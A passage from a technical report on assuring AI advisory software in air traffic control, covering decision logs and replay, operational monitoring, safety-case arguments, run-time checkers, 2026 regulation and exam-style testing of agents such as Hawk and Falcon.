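| Alternatives considered | Left 5 degrees: 4.7 miles, too close. Left 15 degrees: 9.8 miles, longer route. Right 10 degrees: 3.0 miles, too close. Climb to 31,000 feet: too close to C after ten minutes |
| Advisory as displayed | 06:00:00, beside B: "Turn left 10 degrees, 7.2 miles behind A". Age of wind data not on screen |
| Controller's response | 06:00:08, changed to 15 degrees |
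| Clearance issued | 06:00:13, "turn left 15 degrees"; correct readback, 06:00:19 |
| What followed | B turned at 06:00:30 and passed 7.1 miles from A at 06:04:50 |

Nobody would normally review this flight, because nothing went wrong. But an investigator who has the record can run program 4.2 with the saved inputs, check that it gives the same advice, and then run it again with the real wind, in which A's headwind is 40 knots stronger. With that wind, the advised turn gives a separation of 4.6 miles, which is below the minimum. The controller's extra five degrees therefore prevented a loss of separation, and the centre has found a fault in its wind feed without an accident.

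The replay has to start with the same program in the same state. Falcon's evolutionary search uses random numbers, so the record would need to include the seed, the starting value used to generate them. Bluebird's learning agent doesn't compare complete plans, so its record would contain the probability of each action and, under "alternatives", a note that the agent considered no other plans.

The "as displayed" field is easy to neglect. A log may show that the program produced a warning even though another window was covering it. The BFU recommended equipment that can replay the controller's display exactly, including the settings and selections. Even an exact replay can't show what a person noticed. At 21:35:00, for example, the Zurich computer sounded a conflict alert at the workstation, and nobody in the room heard it.

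The record should also include advisories that the controller ignored or that expired, since a list of only the answered ones would leave out the busiest moments. The record doesn't give the controller's reasons, so somebody has to ask for them. A controller who chose 15 degrees may have been wary of the wind, or may always turn aircraft by 15 degrees.

### Warning signs during operation

Live monitoring may reveal a problem before the next advisory, while a reconstruction comes after the event. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person stops or changes a single output, from systemic oversight, where people look for trends across many cases and change the system. An advisory system needs both, with a named person who can switch it off at an agreed threshold.

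Data quality is the easiest thing to monitor. Software can check the age of each feed, look for aircraft that appear in one source but not another, and compare past predictions with where the aircraft are now. If an aircraft's headwind is 40 knots stronger than forecast, it falls about 0.7 miles further behind its predicted position every minute. One late aircraft could be flying slowly, but if all the eastbound aircraft are late and the westbound ones are early, the wind forecast is the likely cause. These checks miss errors that all the sources share, and they are slow to detect a clearance that the controller hasn't entered.

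A monitor for unfamiliar traffic compares the current situation with the cases used in training. A simple version measures how far each input is from its training average, in standard deviations:

z = (current value − average) / standard deviation

If the training aircraft flew at 450 knots on average with a standard deviation of 20, one flying at 350 knots scores −5 and should trigger a warning. A better monitor also checks inputs together, because checking them one at a time can miss an odd combination, such as a speed that is normal at low level but very unusual at 36,000 feet. The warning means that the training data contained little similar traffic, but the advice may still be good. Advice can also be bad when the traffic is familiar, as with A and B, which looked completely ordinary with the nine-hour-old wind.

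Model confidence is harder to use. For a learning agent, one measure is entropy, which shows how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the possible actions:

H = −Σ p ln p

With five actions, H is 1.61 if all are equally likely and 0.22 if one has a probability of 96 percent and the others 1 percent each. A high value can be harmless, for instance when a left turn and a right turn would both work. Wrong data can produce a low value, which shows only that one action is strongly preferred. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* proposes checking another such signal, the network's estimate of future reward, against results in a trial. That is sensible, but controllers will have changed some of the advice, so the trial won't show directly how the original advice would have turned out.

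A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that controllers accept it inattentively. Engineers can tell which by replaying past advice. Suppose a centre shows 20,000 advisories in a month and controllers change or refuse 600, or 3 percent. Engineers replay all 20,000 with the real winds and find 60 that would not have ensured separation. Controllers had changed or refused 40 of these and accepted the other 20, a third of the bad advice.

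The replay needs data the software lacked at the time, or it will repeat the software's mistakes. It also can't count conflicts for which the software gave no advice. But it uses errors that occur naturally, so nobody has to plant bad advice in live traffic.

Patterns in controllers' responses are also useful. If controllers start refusing climb advisories after a software update, engineers should look at the update. If one sector refuses far more advisories than the others, the software may not account for a local procedure. Shorter response times could mean that controllers have learned to check faster or that they have stopped checking. Replaying the bad advisories would help to tell which.

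### Surveillance and blame

The same records show how long each controller takes to respond, how often they disagree with the software and how often they are wrong. The BFU also wanted recordings of background conversation and noise at controllers' workstations, like those from cockpit microphones. This would help investigators, but most people would dislike working beside a microphone their manager might listen to.

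Fear of blame can also distort the data. If a controller refuses correct advice and something goes wrong, the log shows that the controller overruled it. If the controller accepts bad advice, at least some of the blame falls on the system. A controller who worries about the log therefore has a reason to accept advice, and the override rate falls even though the advice hasn't improved.

IFATCA rejects the usual division between human and technical failure. It argues that because people also build the technology, every failure is human and the question is how to divide responsibility. That is a good reason to record the software version and settings as carefully as the controller's clicks. A record of the 10-degree turn that left out the old wind file would describe only what the controller did.

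Just culture is aviation's main answer to the fear of blame. Under the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, front-line staff aren't punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Regulation 996/2010 restricts non-investigative use of investigators' material, including voice recordings from inside control rooms, although the competent national authority can still order disclosure.

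Separating investigation from blame has practical benefits. The BFU's report states that its only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The Zurich controller gave evidence four times and answered every question fully. His account helped to establish that he hadn't known about the missing alert and that he had seen the Tupolev start to descend and considered the problem solved, which no log could have shown. But the report's stated purpose doesn't bind the courts, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

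The European reporting rules also deal mainly with safety occurrences, whereas an advisory system would record thousands of ordinary decisions a day. A centre would need its own agreement with controllers on who may see these records, for what purpose and for how long. Removing names wouldn't make the records anonymous, since anyone with the roster could work out who was alone on duty at 21:35. It would be more useful to give individual figures to the controller and an instructor, who can correct a habit of accepting bad climb advisories, and to keep the figures from line managers.

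Protection from punishment achieves little if the organisation doesn't act on what it learns. In May 2001 the same controller was involved in a loss of separation, also while working a sector alone. The company held a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of what was said, and added a distance scale to the radar screens. Controllers went on working alone at night, and on 1 July 2002 the fallback mode had removed the distance scale as well.

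## How the safety case for an advisory system is argued

The night shift at Zurich depended on the assumptions that one controller could handle all the traffic and that he would know which of his tools were out of service. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, an organisation has to write down such assumptions and give evidence for them before relying on them.

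Under EU Regulation 2017/373, a company that provides air traffic control must assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment together. It must argue that the changed system will meet its safety criteria and keep meeting them, and it must decide what to monitor. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU and now has its own version. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's checklist, *Compliance Matrix UK Regulation (EU) No 2017/373 Organisational Requirements* (2026), has three sections on managing changes, one of which applies only to companies that provide air traffic services.

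The regulation covers a new advisory system whether or not it uses AI, and it treats the software and the controller as parts of one system, so showing that the software works is not enough. NATS's *A2URE project* describes a study with the University of York on how the company's existing process could apply to software that makes decisions. The study found gaps and produced a method for gathering safety evidence while designers are still working on a tool.

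### From the top claim to the evidence

Suppose a centre wants to use the software that advised on aircraft A and B. Its top claim might be:

*In sector 12, with two controllers and up to 40 aircraft an hour, controllers who approve or reject this software's proposed headings and levels will keep aircraft apart at least as safely as they do today.*

If the centre later raises the limit to 50 aircraft, or lets advice take effect unless somebody vetoes it, the old evidence no longer supports the claim. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, suggests that regulators ask early what a system should not be used for. Software with no weather data, for example, should not be used to steer aircraft around thunderstorms.

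The top claim depends on several smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The centre has found the important hazards | Workshops with controllers, incident reports, deliberate faults in simulation | Nobody thought of a wind feed that stops overnight |
| The software meets its safety requirements | Reviews, tests, analysis of the training data | The tests used perfect radar data |
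| Controllers catch the unsafe advice that remains | Simulations with unannounced errors | The controllers were expecting errors |
| Controllers can manage if the advice stops | Unannounced shutdowns at 40 aircraft an hour | The shutdowns came only in light traffic |
| The centre will notice if any of this changes | Alarm thresholds and a named person who can switch the software off | The monitor uses the same faulty data as the software |

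A reviewer should probably spend most time on the last column, because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, describe a method for finding hazards from a European research project. The team first lists everything that can vary, from normal sensor errors and typical reaction times to rare failures, and then combines these into critical scenarios. Combining them helps because many of the conditions are harmless by themselves. For example, a stopped wind feed is harmless until the jet stream moves.

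### Missing, late, wrong and persuasive advice

The hazards of an advisory system include at least these four. The time limits are illustrative.

| Hazard | Example | Safety requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing advice | The program stops, and its empty list looks as if there were no conflicts | The screen shows within five seconds that advice has stopped | Shutdowns without warning during simulations |
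| Late advice | "Climb B" appears 18 seconds before the deadline | The software shows no advisory with less than 45 seconds left to decide | Timing logs from the heaviest traffic |
| Wrong advice | The software proposes C's level for B because C is missing from its data | A separate check compares two surveillance sources before the advice appears | Tests that remove aircraft from one source |
| Persuasive but wrong advice | "Turn left 10 degrees, 7.2 miles behind A", from a nine-hour-old wind forecast | The controller can tell that the forecast is old in time to choose a safer action | Simulations with a frozen forecast |

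Missing advice is harmless only if the controller can work as they did before the system was introduced. This requires that traffic in the sector has not increased and that the controller is still looking for conflicts.

The requirement that prevents late advice can cause missing advice. If the software finds a conflict with 40 seconds left, it will not propose a remedy when the controller most needs one. The designer could keep the conflict warning on the screen and remove only the proposed climb, so that the controller at least starts looking. Analysts have to examine side effects like this in the safety case, or they will count the requirement as a gain.

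Persuasive advice has a separate row because its precise wording can weaken the controller's own check.

### An observability requirement and its evidence

The old wind forecast shows how an observability requirement gets into the argument. The centre claims that controllers will catch a turn that leaves too little room. They can do so only if something on the screen distinguishes a good turn from a bad one. So the claim about controllers depends on a claim about the display, and the centre has to write a requirement for it:

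*When the wind forecast has missed two updates, a controller considering an advised turn can tell this early enough to choose a wider turn or a climb.*

The centre then needs an ordinary software test to show that the correct time appears beside the advisory, even when the program that checks the feed has crashed. It also needs an analysis like Degani and Heymann's to find states that need different actions but produce the same display.

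Those two can succeed even if nobody reads the label. The third is therefore a simulation in which the forecast freezes without warning. It tests whether controllers choose a safer option within the 1.3 minutes available for the 15-degree turn.

How many runs would this take? If the safety case assumes that controllers miss the problem at most once in ten times, the centre needs 29 independent runs without a single miss to support that with 95 percent confidence:

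0.9²⁹ = 0.047

If the centre allows one miss, it needs 46 runs. Good displays are also likely to fail the test. With a true miss rate of one in 20, the centre would see at least one miss in 29 runs about 77 percent of the time, so it should plan for many more runs than the minimum.

A good result with the wind forecast gives no information about aircraft C. If C is missing from every display, the controller has nothing to notice, and the centre needs a different defence.

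It may be better to avoid the requirement. If the software stops advising turns after two missed updates, the centre no longer depends on a busy controller reading a label. The centre must then deal with missing advice, which is usually easier to make visible.

### Assurance of the software and its data

Testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the target for civil aircraft electronics as about one catastrophic fault in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by running the equipment would take about three billion hours without a fault, or some 340,000 years. Aviation therefore also relies on evidence about how the software was built. Engineers trace each requirement to the part of the program that meets it, review that part and test it.

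This works fairly well for an agent like Hawk, because a reviewer can find and read the rule that implements a requirement, such as a ban on climbing into an occupied level. It works badly for Project Bluebird's learning agent. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, its network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,320 adjustable numbers. The network is tiny by modern AI standards, but no single number in it corresponds to the 5-mile minimum.

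"Learning assurance" is an attempt to fill the gap with evidence about the data and the training. In a two-year EASA-managed project, researchers looked for practical ways to provide this evidence. They examined whether the data are complete and representative, whether the model works on cases that weren't in its training data, and whether small disturbances change its output. For A and B, a reviewer might ask whether the training included heavy aircraft that climb at 500 feet per minute, and whether a one-knot change in speed can switch the advice from left to right.

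A reinforcement-learning agent learns in a simulator, so the safety case must cover the simulator too. The centre would have to show that the agent leaves enough margin for the simulator's errors, such as those in its descent rates. The case study also warns that if the reward's designers gave too little weight to a rare, dangerous situation, the agent will handle that situation badly every time. An explanation of a single clearance may not reveal why.

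Live data raise a further problem, because the agent trained on complete and tidy inputs. The British checklist requires "aeronautical data" to be accurate, traceable, timely and complete, and people must independently verify anything entered by hand. But these rules apply to information sent to the aeronautical information service, such as routes and navigation aids. They don't cover a controller who turns an aircraft and forgets to enter the turn, so the safety case has to address that separately.

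### Will the controller catch the error?

The simplest argument for an advisory system multiplies two numbers. Suppose 1 advisory in 1,000 is unsafe and controllers miss 1 in 10 of those. (These figures and the others in this calculation are illustrative and don't come from measurements.) Then the share of advisories that are unsafe and get through is:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The multiplication is correct only if the second number is the miss rate *for the advice that is actually unsafe*:

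P(unsafe and accepted) = P(unsafe) × P(missed, given unsafe)

A centre will be tempted to use a miss rate from a test in which the controllers had good data and the software made obvious mistakes. In service, the software's mistakes may come from the same data that the controller sees. If C has vanished from the radar feed, the software advises the climb because C isn't there, and the controller approves it for the same reason. Suppose this raises the miss rate to 9 in 10:

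1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

Nine times as many unsafe advisories now get through, although the software makes no more mistakes than before.

Not every error will come from shared data. If s is the share that does, the overall miss rate is:

0.1(1 − s) + 0.9s

When s is one quarter, controllers miss 30 percent of unsafe advice, and 3 in 10,000 advisories are unsafe and go undetected. To keep that rate below 2 in 10,000, the centre would have to keep s below one eighth. So it needs to know where the software's errors come from as well as how many there are.

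Busy traffic can spoil the calculation without any missing data. Here is a sector where unsafe advice and missed errors both become more common in busy periods:

| | Quiet periods | Busy periods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all advisories | 80 percent | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Advice that is unsafe | 0.5 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Miss rate in a test with errors spread evenly | 5 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
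| Unsafe advice that gets through | 0.25 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The two averages are the same as in the first calculation, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but twice as much unsafe advice gets through. The averages don't show that the errors occur when the controller has the least time to find them.

The assumed miss rate also determines how good the software has to be. Suppose a centre receives 20,000 advisories a month, or 240,000 a year, and tolerates one accepted unsafe advisory a year. If controllers miss one in ten unsafe advisories, the software can produce one in every 24,000 advisories. If they miss nine in ten, it can produce only one in every 216,000. A manufacturer who finds the second target too difficult will be tempted to assume a lower miss rate, because that costs much less than improving the software.

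EASA's paper says that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Hobbs and Li's definition of a human-in-the-loop system includes time to evaluate the recommendation. By that standard, a controller with 18 seconds to judge a climb might not count as in the loop, even with an "accept" button on the screen.

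Some unsafe clearances will still meet another barrier, such as the short-term conflict alert or TCAS, but the same question of independence applies to these barriers. The alert uses the centre's surveillance data, so it may also miss C. TCAS communicates directly with other aircraft's transponders, so it's better protected against a fault on the ground.

### A simple checker beside a complicated adviser

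A designer can put a much simpler program after a learned model instead of proving that the model is safe. Hobbs and Li call this run-time assurance. The model, whose inner workings are too hard to verify, proposes an action, and the simpler program, whose workings are fully known, checks the action and blocks or changes it if it breaks a safety limit. They consider this the most likely way to get advanced control systems approved in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

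For A and B, the checker could use the formulas for the time and distance of closest approach. It would test the advised heading against every nearby aircraft, repeat the test with a wind 40 knots stronger and a pilot who responds 30 seconds late, and block the advice if any distance was below 5 miles. The 10-degree turn would fail and the 15-degree turn would pass. The checker would give this protection even with the nine-hour-old forecast, because its test allows for a bad wind and doesn't require a measurement of the actual wind.

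Engineers can review every line of such a program, but testing the learned model exhaustively is impractical. The two-aircraft version takes ten input numbers. If an engineer divided the range of each into only 100 steps, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them at a million per second would take about three million years. Engineers can and should sample the most dangerous combinations instead, but they will never know what the learned model does in all the others.

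How much the checker helps depends on its data. Take a million advisories, of which 1,000 are unsafe, a quarter of them because of shared faulty data. Controllers miss 1 in 10 ordinary errors and 9 in 10 shared ones. The checker catches 99 percent of the ordinary errors:

| Arrangement | Ordinary errors shown to controllers | Shared-data errors shown to controllers | Unsafe advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
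| No checker | 750 | 250 | 300 |
| Checker using the same data | about 8 | 250 | 226 |
| Checker with a second source that catches 80 percent of shared-data errors | about 8 | 50 | 46 |

In a laboratory, the first checker stops nearly every ordinary mistake, but it reduces the accepted errors by only a quarter. It passes the climb towards C because it can't detect C either. A fairly mediocre second source of data helps much more. Running three copies of the network and taking a vote, as aircraft do with their computers, would fail for the same reason, because all three would make the same mistake. Hobbs and Li also doubt that redundancy is the best remedy for AI.

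A checker can also be too strict. If it allows for an 80-knot wind error and a two-minute delay, it will keep blocking good advice, and controllers will learn to ignore it or ask for its removal. Hobbs and Li's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, which takes control from the pilot just before a crash, but only after the point where a human pilot would have acted. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. By the time of their paper, it had been credited with saving 13 pilots. Even so, one pilot in an earlier study thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off.

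That system checks a pilot instead of a neural network. An air traffic centre could likewise run the checker on the controller's clearances, whether or not they came from the software. This would catch a controller who rejects good advice and chooses something worse.

The fighter's remedy is also simple, since it always rolls the wings level and pulls up. An advisory system can do something even simpler and withhold its advice, but that leaves A and B on course to lose separation. Mallard's fallback of sending both aircraft to unoccupied levels would be a better default, as long as the program that identifies those levels has good data.

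The checker covers only the limits written into it. It won't detect that a heading leads out of the airway in seven minutes, or that the next sector expects B at 30,000 feet, unless it has rules for those as well. Each new rule makes the checker harder to verify, and enough of them will turn it into a second complicated adviser.

Regulators may give some credit for independent checks. EASA suggests that tools may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that they are fit for their purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The passage concerns tools that approved organisations use, so applying it to live traffic advice is a stretch. A controller's approval is not full or independent verification if the controller uses the same data as the system and has 18 seconds to decide, though a manufacturer would probably like to count it.

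### Which rules apply in late 2026

Regulation 2017/373 covers the change a centre makes, while a second set of EU rules, from 2023, covers the equipment itself. Under Regulation 2023/1768, equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft needs a certificate, and less critical equipment needs only a declaration. A system that advises on separation would probably need a certificate. The companion Regulation 2023/1769 covers the organisations that design and make the equipment. Britain had left the EU by then, so the British version of the EU rules doesn't include either regulation. A certificate for the software wouldn't show that the controllers in sector 12 can catch its mistakes, so the centre would still have to make that argument itself.

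The EU's AI Act applies much less directly than many summaries suggest. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, for example, describes air traffic control applications as likely to be high-risk, with duties to assess conformity, document training data and monitor the system. Under the Act, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

One route is Annex I, a list of product laws. It includes the EU's main aviation regulation, but only for unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Software that advises a controller about airliners isn't on the list. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, only a few of the Act's articles apply even to the listed drones. The other route is Annex III, a list of uses. In the Act as adopted in 2024,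 the entry on infrastructure includes road traffic but doesn't mention air traffic.

The high-risk requirements can still affect an advisory system through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows that the 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. "Take into account" leaves the Commission much freedom, and aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. A manufacturer can't avoid these rules by calling its product an efficiency tool, because under the amended Act any AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

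(The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exemption, so a live trial can't rely on it.)

EASA has started to write aviation rules for AI with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists Regulation 2017/373 and the 2023 equipment rules among those affected. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference lists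 the first proposal but not a second.

Until those rules exist, EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper. The proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which covers systems built on explicit rules or logic (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*). Both additions are relevant here because Bluebird has an agent of each kind.

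In Britain, the CAA's guidance on AI, CAP2970, covers transparency, explainability and human oversight. The Bluebird case study describes this guidance as emerging and incomplete, and says that Britain has no established route for approving reinforcement-learning advice in live traffic. In the United States, the FAA's AI safety assurance roadmap sets out principles and planned work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report about equipment on aircraft, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify AI with confidence.

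The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, have been developing a joint machine-learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It would give manufacturers an agreed process for developing machine-learning systems and regulators a basis for checking them. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, now gives the end of the year. The group plans a separate study of how far the standard falls short for reinforcement learning, so a manufacturer of a system like Bluebird's learning agent will have to wait longer for clear guidance.

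| Document | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373, EU and UK versions | In force | The centre must assess the change, including the controllers' part |
| Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | In force in the EU | The equipment and its makers need approval or a declaration |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly indirect, through aviation rules |
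| EASA's Notice 2025-07 | Proposal from November 2025 | None yet, but a good indication of what is coming |
| EASA's Concept Paper | Second issue published in 2024; comments on the third closed on 12 August 2026 | Guidance |
| CAP2970 | Guidance, still incomplete according to the Bluebird case study | A guide to what the CAA may ask for |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | A plan, with no approval procedure of its own |
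| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft on 27 October 2026, due on 31 December | None until it is published and regulators accept it |

A centre introducing an advisory system now would therefore work mainly under general safety and equipment rules. It would have to agree with its regulator, case by case, on what counts as enough evidence for the learned part.

### Approval after the first update

A traditional approval covers a fixed design. The centre assesses one version of the program, the regulator accepts the safety argument, and the program then stays unchanged. This also suits a learned model, because the designers can freeze it. In the Bluebird case study, the agent doesn't learn during the trial. The FAA's roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

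The traffic, the aircraft and the controllers can change even when the software stays the same. A new type of airliner may climb faster than any in the training data. Controllers who checked every advisory in the first month may check only one in five after a year, and the miss rate in the safety case will then be out of date.

Lanzi and colleagues argue that certification should continue throughout a system's life, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for doing this. Monitoring helps by letting a centre check its safety assumptions against results. A centre that assumed one unsafe advisory in 1,000 should find about 20 among the 20,000 it shows each month. If that assumption were correct, 30 or more would occur by chance in only about 2 percent of months, so 30 would be a reasonable threshold for an investigation. The centre should set the threshold in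 advance, because managers who depend on the extra capacity can otherwise find reasons to delay.

A weakness of continuing assurance is that a manufacturer may offer thin evidence at the start and promise to gather the rest through monitoring. That is acceptable for delays or clumsy turns, which happen often enough to measure, but it is a poor way to learn about collisions. A shadow trial, in which controllers never see the advice, would be a safer place to start.

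Updates are the hardest part of the safety case. When an engineer changes one rule in Hawk, a reviewer can concentrate on that rule and whatever depends on it. Retraining a neural network can change nearly all of its weights at once, so a version that fixes late climbs may also turn aircraft differently in conflicts that nobody meant to affect.

As a first test, engineers can run program 4.3 on the centre's records of the past year's 240,000 advisories and look at the cases where its advice differs from that of 4.2. If 2 percent differ, a small team with a computer can check those 4,800 cases for separation, using the real winds. The centre would still need simulations in which the new advice changes the traffic.

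It would also need controllers in some of them, because the one-in-ten miss rate came from tests of 4.2. If 4.3 turns aircraft where 4.2 used to climb them, the centre can't use the old figure in the new safety case without testing it again.

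## Prototypes, simulator tests and live trials as evidence

By the time a centre is comparing version 4.3 of its program with version 4.2, it has spent years on the software, and a confusing display is expensive to fix. It can start collecting evidence before anyone has written a program. Later it can test the software alone in a simulator, then run it on live traffic without showing controllers its advice, and finally show the advice to a controller who is separating real aircraft.

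### A person behind the screen

NATS and the University of York began with a paper study, A2URE, which produced the method for gathering safety evidence during design. According to NATS, the study started in January 2021. A York PhD researcher worked with NATS on the study's three reports, one of which reviewed what tends to go wrong between controllers and automation. NATS specialists refined the method in a workshop. Nobody used a tool in A2URE, so it produced a plan for collecting evidence but no evidence about how controllers behave.

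The WIZARD project, in which a hidden "wizard" stands in for the software, tested the early steps of that method. According to the University of York's *Wizard of Oz prototyping for automated decision-making tools in air traffic control*, the team turned its interviews with controllers into requirements and held workshops on situations users might face. The team recommends starting with cardboard and whiteboards before moving to digital versions. The final sessions used two interactive digital prototypes.

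The University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction* reports that many participants forgot that a person was simulating the automation or assumed that it was real, even though they had heard beforehand how the Wizard of Oz method worked. The team therefore advises explaining the simulation to all participants again afterwards.

A centre could use a wizard to test many of the problems with aircraft A, B and C. The wizard could advise the climb towards C and see whether the user looks for traffic at 31,000 feet, or hand B back at 3 minutes and see whether the user notices. If nobody notices, the designers can move the symbol and try again the next day.

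Iacovides and Heeramun (2024) conclude in *Using WIZARD of Oz prototyping to explore the safe automated-decision making tools* that the method is feasible and could support a preliminary safety assessment by finding hazards early. This claim is reasonable and modest. York's guidance doesn't report the number of participants or how many errors were caught, so a centre can't use a miss rate from WIZARD in a safety case.

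A hidden person also makes different mistakes from the software. A controller playing the software would see C on the radar and wouldn't propose the climb unless the script required it. The wizard's other advice would resemble a colleague's, which may be easier to accept than the odd but safe detours that an optimising program finds. The script can include software errors, but only those that somebody has thought of.

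### An exam for trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues argue that researchers have usually tested programs' clearances on simplified problems that differ too much from real air traffic control. Their alternative, Machine Basic Training, adapts the five-month course that NATS gives new trainees.

The agent controls simulated traffic in Medway, an invented sector. It can practise on about 30 exercises. The exam uses three other 30-minute exercises, which the organisers keep hidden. An instructor watches each run, grades the agent on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the reasons. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each subject. A candidate must be satisfactory in every subject to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. An isolated small error probably won't fail a candidate, but a pattern of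 errors may.

| Agent and test date | Subjects passed | Subjects failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon, the agent that searches for efficient plans, did well in coordination because its program treats the agreed exit conditions as a requirement. Hawk, the agent with written rules, let three aircraft miss their exit levels in January, one by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers changed the rules to give exit levels more priority and spot conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

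Falcon never lost separation but still failed on safety, because it hadn't always ensured that separation would hold.

Three exercises are also too few for a count of losses to mean much. If an agent loses separation in 63 percent of exercises, it will still get through three exercises without a loss about one time in 20:

0.37³ = 0.05

Three exercises without an incident therefore can't rule out a very poor agent. An instructor learns much more from the same 90 minutes, because they count an unprotected climb as a fault even when no incident follows. Hawk's runs had six failures to ensure separation, an average of one every 15 minutes.

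Hawk's improvement looks real, but its size is uncertain. The paper describes one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk took the same set in August, its developers had already received detailed comments on how it handled those exercises. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) mention 12 versions of the trainees' assessment in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, so a fresh set should be available for the next attempt.

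The exam is also easier than the one that trainees take. The agents send instructions directly to the simulator rather than by radio, their agreements with other sectors are mostly fixed in advance, and the organisers can switch off the wind. A trainee who passes also goes on to more advanced training before becoming a controller. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. That is true by number of subjects, but Hawk's grade didn't change for safety, the subject that would worry a centre most.

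### Whether the instructors agree

A strict instructor could fail an agent that a lenient one would pass. Carvell and colleagues checked for this with 19 runs of about half an hour each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently.

The team measured agreement between the instructors in two ways. Spearman's rho, which compares how two instructors rank the runs, averaged 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

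The two results sound like separate confirmations, but they are almost the same measurement. For m instructors who all rank the same runs:

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives an average rho of 0.58.

The team also shuffled the scores at random many times, and the shuffled scores agreed much less than the real ones. The instructors scored agents as consistently as they scored trainees. This is useful because they might have had no shared idea of how to mark a machine.

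Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. For individual pairs of instructors, "moderate" would be a better word. If r is the agreement between two instructors and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k instructors is roughly:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The figure is 0.59 for one instructor, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. In the exam, one instructor watches each run. The assessor's review gives some protection, but a decision as important as a pass in safety would justify paying for three instructors per run.

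### Passing alone and advising a controller

In the exam, the agents Hawk and Falcon issued every clearance themselves, without a controller accepting or refusing any. Their grades therefore measure the quality of the clearances but not how well a controller would work with them as advice.

The difference can matter even if the advice is good. Hawk's planning grade rose partly because it began moving aircraft into position early, so that they could climb or descend later. As an adviser, Hawk would propose the early heading, and a controller who saw no need for it might refuse. Hawk would then have to resolve a conflict it usually avoids, from a position it may never have reached in the exam. Developers could test for this by replacing one in five of the agent's clearances with a controller's and seeing whether its grades fall.

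An agent that fails exercises on its own could still help a controller who knows its weaknesses, and controllers who stop checking its work could make even an agent that passes harmful. To test for both effects, a centre could run the same exercises with a controller alone, an agent alone, a controller with the agent's advice, and a controller whose advice includes planted errors. Instructors could then mark the replays without knowing which setup each one showed.

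Bluebird has most of the equipment for such a test. Its simulator lets controllers and agents work the same traffic, and a controller can take over individual aircraft. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of a simple display for Mallard that would show planned paths and clearances for a controller to review. They leave testing it with controllers to future work. MAHALO did test advice on controllers, but neither account of it describes planted errors.

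### Checking the simulator

All of these tests depend on the simulator's accuracy. If a simulated aircraft climbs too fast, a conflict that the exam's designers intended may not occur, and the agent gets credit for resolving it anyway.

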